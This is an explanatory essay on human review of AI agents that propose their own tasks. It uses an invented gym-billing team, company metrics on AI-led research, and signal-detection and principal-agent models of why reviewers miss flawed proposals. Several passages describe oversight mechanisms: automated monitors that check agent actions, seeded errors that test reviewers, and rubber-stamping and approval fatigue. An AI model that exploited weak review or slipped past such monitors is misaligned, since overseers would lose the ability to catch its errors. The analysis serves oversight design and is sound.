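# Human oversight of AI agents that propose tasks: who sets the work, who checks it, and which errors are caught

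## What changes when an AI agent proposes the task?

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person checks what the agent does and can correct or stop it. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps with tools, such as editing files or running code, with little direction between steps. Usually a person starts the work by writing an instruction and later checks the result. Some agents now also propose the work themselves. A reviewer then approves, edits or rejects the proposal, which may be a task, plan or goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reviewer is often also the person who wants the work done, which blurs the line between user and overseer. Companies and regulators count on this person to catch mistakes, but which mistakes the person can catch depends a good deal on who came up with the task.

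In an invented example, a small team maintains the billing software for a chain of gyms in New York. A customer complains that an invoice from the evening of 31 January has a February date. A developer reproduces the fault and tells the agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, finds that the software takes its dates from a clock set to London time, changes a few lines and adds a test. The developer issues a trial invoice for 11 p.m. on 31 January, sees the right date and accepts the change.

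Now suppose that nobody has asked for anything. The agent has scanned the team's code over the weekend, and on Monday morning eight suggested tasks are waiting, each with a short rationale and a button that starts the work:

1. Correct the date on invoices issued late on the last day of a month.
2. Delete an export script that no other code calls.
3. Move the payment code to the current version of a library.
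4. Limit how often someone can try a password on the staff login page.
5. Add tests for refunds.
6. Merge two nearly identical functions that calculate discounts.
7. Speed up the monthly report.
8. Rewrite some unclear error messages.

The team has half an hour. It approves seven of the tasks and dismisses number 4. Google's *Suggested Tasks* describes a real feature of this kind in the coding agent Jules. Jules scans a codebase, shows each suggestion with its context and rationale, and waits for the developer to click Start or dismiss it.

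### Which parts of the work move to the machine

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a standard way to analyse such arrangements in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each part to a different extent, and the choice matters because automation replaces some human work and changes the work people still do.

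| Part of the work | The team names the fault | The agent sends eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A customer and a developer notice the wrong date; the agent reads the code around it | The agent scans the code |
| Analysing it | The developer judges that the date is wrong and matters; the agent traces the cause | The agent picks out what looks like a problem and gives a reason |
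| Choosing what to do | The developer chooses the task; the agent chooses the repair | The agent draws up the list; the team picks from it |
| Doing it | The agent | The agent |

The bottom row is the same in both columns, so anyone who watched only the agent's coding would see no difference between the two Mondays. The change is in the rows above, where people used to notice things and decide that they mattered. The team now keeps only part of the work in the third row.

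The agent with a named fault to fix still makes some planning decisions, which cover what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. It chose how to repair the clock. Its other choices were execution decisions, such as which file to change or which command to run. When the agent proposes the tasks, it also makes a first attempt at the largest planning decision, what the team should spend its week on.

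Proposing tasks is different from working without supervision. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, from proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. One agent could work alone for six hours on the invoice fault and never suggest anything, while another could fill the team's dashboard with ideas but touch no file until someone clicks. Tighter permissions would restrain the first agent but would not improve the quality of the second agent's suggestions.

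### What a person approves, and who acts on it

"A human approved it" can refer to three different things. The smallest is a single action, as when the agent asks to run a command halfway through the invoice repair and the developer allows it or doesn't. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual settings, which let a developer allow every use of a given tool, decide case by case, or forbid the tool.

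A plan for a given goal is a larger thing to approve. The team wants the dates fixed, the agent explains how it would fix them, and the team approves that method. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a system for this kind of review, where the agent submits plans, draft emails or code to a browser page and waits for a person to edit or approve them.

The largest decision is whether to pursue the goal at all. An interface may combine this decision with approval of the plan. A developer who clicks Start on a Jules suggestion accepts both that the problem is worth solving and that the agent's way of solving it is sound. A reviewer who has examined the plan closely may then feel that they have examined the goal too.

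There is some evidence that people who carefully review one part of an agent's work do not necessarily review other parts as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The data are self-reported, the researchers did not design the sample to be representative, and the comparison covers code and actions but not goals. Still, the finding makes the claim "our developers review everything carefully" less informative than it sounds.

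If a person does the approved work, the proposal gets a second look with little extra effort. A developer deleting the export script by hand, for example, may open it and wonder who wrote it. If the same agent does the work, as with Jules, any misreading behind the proposal can carry over into the work. Other agents may also do it. In *Agentsway* (2025), a proposed method for software teams built around agents, a prompting agent turns each approved task into detailed instructions for separate coding agents. The coding agents therefore work from a different text than the one the team approved, which is presumably why the method also publishes those instructions for people to review.

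### Four errors in one Monday

Two terms for what can go wrong come from research on cockpit automation. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes commission errors as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. Omission errors are failures to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. When an AI agent proposes tasks, a commission error is approving or following a wrong suggestion, and an omission error is failing to do something necessary because the agent did not suggest it.

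The team's error of commission is approving number 2, the deletion of the export script. No other code calls the script because the company's accountants run it by hand every quarter. The agent deletes it correctly, all the tests pass, and a reviewer who reads the code change line by line finds nothing to object to.

In number 3, the library did need updating, but the agent overlooks a changed default and the software now rounds some charges the wrong way. This is an execution error, a sound task carried out badly. It could just as easily have happened in the repair the team ordered itself, and ordinary code review and testing exist to catch it.

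Dismissing number 4 was a wrongful rejection, because the team assumed that the hosting company already limits password attempts, and it doesn't. Errors like this tend to go unnoticed because a rejected task produces no work that could fail.

The error of omission is that the agent's list leaves out the nightly backup, which has been failing for three weeks. The backup's logs are outside the code that the agent scans. The backup service emails a warning each morning, but the developer who used to check that inbox on Mondays now spends that half hour on the list. Reviewing the eight suggestions more strictly would not reveal the failure, so the team could still lose its data.

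Google's *Measuring what matters with Jules* gives an early indication of how often a short list lacks the item that matters. In a preliminary test on the company's internal code, the agent's top five recommendations for harder problems included a correct diagnosis 33% of the time when it had two rounds to explore, and 57% when it had three. This was a small trial of one system by its maker. A missing item also becomes an error of omission only if people stop looking for themselves.

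An agent can be right to leave something out, since nobody wants eighty suggestions. Bui and Evangelopoulos treat silence as one of four actions a proactive agent can take, along with notifying, asking a question and drafting a piece of work. The agent should choose the action whose expected benefit to the developer most exceeds the disruption it causes, and stay silent when no message would help more than it disrupts. But in public material on five deployed coding agents, they found none that documented silence as an explicit choice. The gym team can't tell whether its agent considered the backups and left them out or never looked at them.

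### Where the standard comes from

The developer who reported the invoice fault knew what a correct invoice looks like before the agent started work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), a paper on improving the software that surrounds an agent, represents a task as a pair, *t* = (*I*, *S*), where *I* is the instruction and *S* is a checklist of conditions for judging whether the agent has completed it. For the invoice, *I* is "fix the date". *S* includes at least the conditions that an invoice issued at 11 p.m. on 31 January has a January date and that the amounts stay the same.

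The developer probably never wrote that last condition down. People leave a lot out of instructions. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, calls a requirement, preference or acceptance criterion a "latent constraint" if it exists before the work starts but is missing from the initial instruction. Such gaps cause trouble for the agent, but they are less serious for oversight than they look, because the developer still knows the missing condition and will recognise a breach when they see it.

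The interventions that Wu and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. Developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. The first and third complaints make sense only if someone requested the work.

With number 2 on the list, the team has no request of its own to compare the proposal with. To judge the deletion, it would have to work out whether anyone outside the codebase uses the script, who would know, how much upkeep it needs, and whether removing it is a better use of an hour than some job that isn't on the list. It would also need some idea of what a harmless deletion looks like afterwards. The agent's rationale is that no other code calls the script. This is true and easy to confirm, but it is the wrong test because people outside the codebase may still use the script. A reviewer who confirms only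 this has checked the proposal against a standard the agent supplied.

Google faced a similar problem when it wanted to grade its own agent. Benchmarks existed for completing well-defined tasks but not for finding worthwhile goals, so the company built one from 705 bugs in its internal codebases. It hypothesized that related bugs that engineers fixed within a short period point to one underlying goal. Grading software is a different job from reviewing a list on a Monday morning, so the comparison is limited. If anything, it makes the reviewer's job look easier than it is, because Google could consult a record of what engineers had fixed, while the gym team has to decide beforehand.

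The contrast is one of degree, because suggestions become harder to judge as they move away from anything a person has written down. A team with a written list of priorities already has part of a standard for judging them. At its launch, the Jules feature looked only for "TODO" comments, the notes that programmers leave in code about work still to be done. Somebody on the team had already thought that work worth doing, so this is a fairly mild case of a machine choosing the goal.

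### Why a high approval rate proves little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestion, or on its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't consult readily accessible evidence against the suggestion, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the suggestion anyway. Suppose the export script opens with a comment saying that the accountants use it. A developer who approves the deletion without opening the file shows the weak form. A developer who reads the comment but still approves the deletion, assuming the agent took the comment into account, shows the strong form.

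Without that comment or any other sign the reviewer could have found, approving the deletion would still be an error of commission, but not automation bias on this account. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. (Half an hour for eight proposals is under four minutes each.) So a count of bad approvals does not measure automation bias unless we also know what the reviewers could have seen and how long they had. The label also affects the remedy. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that talk of "over-reliance" encourages organisations to retrain people, which does not address all of the causes.

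Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without an examination that could have led to rejection. The term describes how someone reached a decision, so a rubber-stamped proposal may still be good. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention as approval requests accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent running and stop looking closely at what they approve. Fatigue can lead to rubber-stamping, but a reviewer facing a deadline may also rubber-stamp the first proposal of the day.

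A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, although people often treat it as proof. The gym team approved seven proposals out of eight. A reviewer with perfect judgement would also have approved seven, keeping the login limit and rejecting the deletion. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 proposals are flawed. A faultless reviewer approves the other 190, or 95%. Someone who rejects every twentieth proposal without reading any also approves 95%, but catches on average only 0.5 of the 10 flawed proposals.

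A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. Google states that Jules uses dismissals to improve its later suggestions, so the rate should rise if the feature works, but it would also rise if developers had stopped reading the suggestions.

Telling these cases apart requires information about how people review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while the approval rate holds steady, whether it fails to rise as the agent's work gets more complex, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. These signs are indirect, since an experienced reviewer may simply be quick. More directly, they suggest planting known errors among the agent's outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches, which tests whether the reviewer would ever reject anything. They add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that such measures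 can become unreliable once people work towards them.

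## How far have AI systems moved from carrying out tasks to proposing them?

People who work with a coding agent still mostly decide what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest.

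The 70% sounds like a measure of how often people choose the task, but it isn't quite that.

### How Anthropic counted the decisions

A classifier, in this case a language model that sorts text into categories, read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It labelled each decision as planning or execution, then attributed it to Claude or to the user. The user's planning share in a session is a simple fraction:

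*user's planning share* = planning decisions attributed to the user ÷ all planning decisions in the session

Suppose the classifier finds three planning decisions in the invoice repair at the gym company: to fix the date, to do it by changing the clock setting, and to accept the work once a trial invoice comes out right. The developer made the first and last, so the developer's share is 67%. If the agent had instead suggested fixing the date, and the developer had then chosen the clock setting and the trial invoice, the share would still be 67%, even though the agent would have made the most important choice.

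Approvals are even harder to attribute, because the classifier must credit each decision to either the user or Claude, even when Claude drafts a plan and the user types "yes, go ahead". The averages don't show how many of the decisions credited to people began as Claude's suggestions.

The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where the agent runs without exchanging messages with a person, for example as a scheduled job. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority. Because a person's prompts drive an interactive session, the sample leans towards work that somebody already wanted. It would mostly miss something like a list of tasks that an agent compiled over a weekend.

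Anthropic checked some of the classifications against automatic records of each session. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the classifier's labels for the type of work, but a record of changed lines can't confirm whose idea the change was. Human labels may not settle that either, since Anthropic notes that many sessions may be too long and complex for those labels to be treated as correct.

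The length of an agent's unsupervised runs doesn't show how much planning people still do, because a person who plans well can leave the agent alone for longer. Another Anthropic analysis found that Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert typically set off about 12 actions, against five for a novice, and precise directions were one of the signs the classifier used to identify experts.

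Some people, though, leave most of the planning to Claude. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. People therefore have the fewest natural occasions to step in when Claude has done most of the planning, which is roughly the opposite of what a cautious overseer would want.

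Keeping the planning decisions also helps only if people know enough to make them. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level or above. Verified success means that a classifier judged the session successful and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so part of the link may come from how confident people sound. The measure also concerns whether people achieved what they set out to do, so the gym team's deletion of the export script, with all its tests passing, could count as a verified success.

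### From fixing a button to planning a quarter

A more useful scale comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude to develop AI. It compares the agent's progress with the way an employee's responsibilities grow:

| What the worker does | Anthropic's example | At the gym company |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a task that someone has specified | Fix an export button that isn't working | Change the clock from London to New York time |
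| Designs an approach to a given goal | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load | Find out why some January invoices have February dates |
| Chooses which problems to work on | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Decide what the team should do this week |

Inside Anthropic, AI now does most of the work in the top row. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of these speedups, because it depends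 on how slow the starting code is. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

Claude now does much of the work in the middle row too. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though a Claude model judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The engineer had not specified a method, but people already knew that the crashes mattered.

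For the bottom row, Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Its best evidence that these gaps are closing comes from a test and a research project, and in both a person had already picked the problem.

### Choosing the next step

The test uses Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended questions, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of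 the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The test does not show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the models only had to improve on a known mistake. Anthropic itself says this is not a like-for-like comparison. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

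The two results allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of moments at which a researcher is about to take a detour, and suppose that every other moment is one with a strong human move. A model with these success rates would then make the better suggestion in a share

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of all moments. If researchers go astray a quarter of the time (an invented figure), the result is 31%. To reach 50%, they would have to go astray in about 68% of moments. Real sessions also contain plenty of moments that are neither mistakes nor strong moves, so this only shows how much the 64% depends on the selection.

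The other weakness is the judge, a Claude model that may prefer what another Claude model writes. The 127 strong moments are evidence that it doesn't always side with Claude, because it didn't do so there. Hindsight may also have biased the judge, which knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. An untried idea can look good next to a known failure. In the strong moments, the judge knew that the researcher's move had worked, so hindsight favoured the researcher. The 64% may therefore be too high and the 20% too low.

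The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because the models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic treats it as an early sign of better research judgement, because everyday research is largely a series of such next-step decisions. That is true once an investigation has begun, but a model could choose every step well and still spend a month on a question that didn't need answering.

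### Designing every experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents ran the whole investigation. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel, and tried again. The open problem was, roughly, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

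Their score had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The result is the share of the distance between them that a method recovers:

*share of the gap recovered* = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, these results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

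The agents also worked longer, for 800 cumulative hours, while two people on an ordinary schedule put in about 80 hours in a week. But the computing cost around $18,000, or about $22.50 per agent hour, so a company could easily afford the extra time. The gap in results is large enough to take seriously even though the comparison was unequal.

Anthropic reports that the agents designed every experiment themselves and that the only meaningful thing people did was set the direction. These agents did far more on their own than one that waits for someone to click on each suggestion. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In the terms used earlier for a task, they supplied both the instruction and the conditions for judging success. Nobody needed to decide whether each experiment was a good idea, because the score would show which ones had worked.

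The gym team has no such score for its eight suggestions. Even where a score exists, it can be an incomplete guide. The project's agents did very well by the rubric, but somebody still had to find out whether their method worked where the company would want to use it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

### When Claude "leads" the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures that the company intends to publish regularly. The one that made headlines was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Readers could easily take this to mean that Claude sets the agenda for a quarter of the work.

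Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which is narrower than it sounds because AI can complete most of a task, but a person still writes the high-level prompt and supervises.

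More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3 itself. Some of the jump to 26% may come from work that was just below the threshold in February, when the agent already did a great deal but needed slightly too much direction.

On this scale, identifying the problem appears only at AL5, where an AI system would also decide what work was necessary, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached that level in any area it measured. The scale has no obvious place for an agent that finds a problem and then waits for approval, because such an agent does part of what defines AL5 while a person keeps the final say. The index might barely change if Claude began suggesting half of Anthropic's projects and managers approved them.

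Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk.

Anthropic also published figures on oversight, mostly about what agents do after they have a task. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system looked for problems afterwards and, according to Mint, passed about 50 cases a week to people. Such a monitor might stop an agent from running a destructive command, but it would block little in a well-executed project that wasn't worth doing.

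### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its priorities, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. The milestone is therefore mostly about carrying out tasks rather than proposing them.

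OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on through design, building, running, analysis and communication. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

That finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and planning takes few of them. "Delete the export script" is four words, and the code that carries out a larger suggestion might run to thousands. Agents could influence what researchers do next a good deal even if planning made up a tiny part of their output.

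Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers had requested these tasks, so the agent often needed steering even when it was given the goal. A person who approves an agent's proposal and then leaves would not be there to steer it.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Fortune (2026) notes that a few researchers seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. A company-wide total can therefore grow quickly without most people changing how they choose their work.

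### What outsiders could check

These figures are all self-reported. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to measure and what to publish, and they measured their own staff or customers. An AI company gains from showing that its agents are powerful, as in "Claude leads a quarter of the work," but it also gains from assuring regulators and the public that people remain in charge, as in "people set the priorities."

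METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

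METR studied how much AI speeds up research rather than who picks the tasks, but the two questions are related. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, a company can speed up a great deal while people still choose the direction.

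Readers can't fully check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

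### Suggestions on sale

Outside the laboratories, developers can already use an agent that proposes tasks: Google's Jules, with its list of suggestions to start or dismiss.

Jules belongs between the middle and bottom rows of Anthropic's scale. It finds problems only in the code it can access, and it doesn't weigh them against the team's other possible work. A manager planning the gym company's next quarter would also consider whether to replace the billing software. The existence of the feature doesn't show how often people accept its suggestions.

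Agents can propose work even in products without a suggestion list, since a developer can ask any chatbot what to do next and follow the answer. Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, initiatives and tools from employees working with its models, far more than the company can pursue. It doesn't say how many of the ideas came from employees and how many from Claude, and the employees might find it hard to tell.

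### How much more the companies expect

On this evidence, agents do most of the execution and increasingly choose the method, at least in software and AI research. They choose the problem much less often. Agents do suggest problems, but the published measures are poor at counting suggestions that a person then approves, so agents could be suggesting many more problems than the companies report.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision by March 2028. The company could have the supervisors choose the problems themselves or approve a list that the system proposes.

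Anthropic outlines three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which it thinks the evidence points to, AI development becomes largely automated, but people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems can design and build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

Much of the disagreement about the last of these concerns "research taste", the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic says that taste may not come from more data and computing power, in which case further progress would need a new idea. But it notes that models were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny and later became good at it, and it suspects that taste may improve in the same way. The next-step test offers some support for this, but only for choices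 within an investigation that a person had started.

People could face many more proposals well before that question is settled. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, even though an automated reviewer reads each proposed change to its code. If agents also produce more ideas than a company can pursue, the people who set its direction will spend more time choosing among ideas that aren't their own.

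## Why would someone reviewing a proposal miss its errors?

Even careful reviewers miss errors, sometimes for sensible reasons. A reviewer who has just read forty sound proposals has reason to expect the next one to be sound. One who thinks the agent understands the code better than they do has less to gain from reading the code themselves. And a reviewer with perfect judgement can still judge only what the agent proposed. Psychologists, economists and political scientists modelled these problems long before AI agents existed.

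### Rare flaws

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the developer at the gym company feels some level of suspicion after reading each proposal, which we can treat as a number. Flawed proposals usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but a sound proposal may have a garbled rationale, and the flawed plan to delete the export script reads well. The developer rejects every proposal that arouses suspicion above some cutoff.

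A lower cutoff raises the detection rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects. It also raises the false alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. How good a trade-off the reviewer can get depends on their sensitivity, written *d′*, which is the gap between their average suspicion of flawed proposals and their average suspicion of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of proposal, with an average of 0 for sound ones and *d′* for flawed ones.

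Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity, *d′*, is 1.5 (an invented value). The reviewer would pick out a flawed proposal about 86% of the time when shown it side by side with a sound one.

The best cutoff also depends on the base rate *p*, the share of proposals that are in fact flawed, and on what each kind of mistake costs. At a suspicion level of *x*, rejecting makes sense if

P(flawed | *x*) × cost of a miss > P(sound | *x*) × cost of a false alarm

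By Bayes' rule, this holds when suspicion *x* is more common among flawed proposals than among sound ones by a factor greater than

*β* = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For the two bell curves, the factor at *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting this equal to *β*, taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the best cutoff:

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*

The detection rate is then Φ(*d′* − *c*) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−*c*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

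If half the proposals are flawed and both mistakes are equally bad, *β* is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The cutoff is 0.75 and the detection rate is Φ(0.75), or 77%. If only 5% are flawed, *β* is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The cutoff rises to 0.75 + 2.94/1.5 = 2.71, and the detection rate falls to Φ(−1.21), or 11%.

| Share of proposals that are flawed | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cutoff | Flaws caught | Sound proposals rejected |
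|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10 | 1.18 | 63% | 12% |

The reviewer is equally capable in all three rows. So many flaws get through in the second row because it has 19 sound proposals for every flawed one. Suppose a proposal looks exactly as suspicious as the average flawed one. That level of suspicion is about three times as common among flawed proposals as among sound ones, but because sound proposals are so much more common, the chance that this one is flawed is only 14%. Approving it is the right decision if approving a flawed proposal is as bad as rejecting a sound one.

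In 200 proposals with 10 flaws, this reviewer catches about one flaw and rejects almost no sound proposals. With the old cutoff of 0.75, the reviewer would catch about eight but also reject 43 sound proposals.

For something like the export script, though, it is hard to defend treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Postponing a harmless cleanup does the team very little harm, while deleting a script that the accountants need could do a good deal. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, *β* falls to 1.9, and a reviewer using the best cutoff catches about six of the ten flaws and rejects about 23 sound proposals. Nearly four in five of the reviewer's rejections are then mistakes. A manager who complains about each mistaken rejection is in effect asking the reviewer to use a higher cutoff.

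More information helps without this trade-off. If the reviewer's sensitivity doubled to 3, and missing a flaw was as bad as rejecting a sound proposal, a reviewer using the best cutoff would catch about 70% of flaws and reject fewer than 1% of sound proposals, even if only 5% of proposals were flawed. The theory treats sensitivity as fixed, but a real reviewer can often raise it by opening the file or phoning the accountants, if there is time.

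Experiments confirm that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied tasks like looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that found the effect with road hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners missed rare targets too.

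People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found a logarithmic relationship, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A team could know that one proposal in twenty is flawed and still almost never see this particular flaw, a script with users outside the codebase.

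A shifting cutoff may not be the whole explanation. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers both detections and false alarms, as a higher cutoff would, but that people also seem to give up searching sooner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts to fix the problem. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms, as a lower cutoff would.

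But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare.

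The study relied on people's own reports and did not control when their minds wandered, so it can't fully separate cause from effect. Mind wandering also can't easily explain why people answered more quickly on empty displays when targets were rare, since they answered more slowly on those displays when their minds wandered. Still, the distinction between a high cutoff and a wandering mind matters for oversight, because a reviewer with a high cutoff should respond to being told that misses are serious, while one whose mind is wandering may not have taken in the proposal at all.

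The effects would probably differ in size for the gym team, because the target in a visual search is somewhere on the screen, while the information that would show the error in the export-script proposal is in the accountants' office.

### When checking doesn't pay

Reviewers also decide how hard to look. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a boss who can overrule a subordinate's recommendation but has to spend effort to learn whether she should. If she knows too little to choose, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, provided she expects it to be better than doing nothing. She then keeps the right to decide, which they call formal authority, while the subordinate has effective control over the decision, which they call real authority.

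Let *B* be the value to the reviewer of her favourite project. She chooses *E*, the probability that she learns enough to pick it, and pays a cost *g*(*E*) that rises more and more steeply. The proposer knows the options with probability *e*. His favourite project is worth *αB* to her on average, so *α* measures how well their interests align. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

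The first term covers the cases where she is informed and takes her favourite. The second covers those where only the proposer is informed and she approves his. Checking a little more gains her *B* but gives up the *eαB* she would have had anyway, so she stops when

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g′*(*E*)

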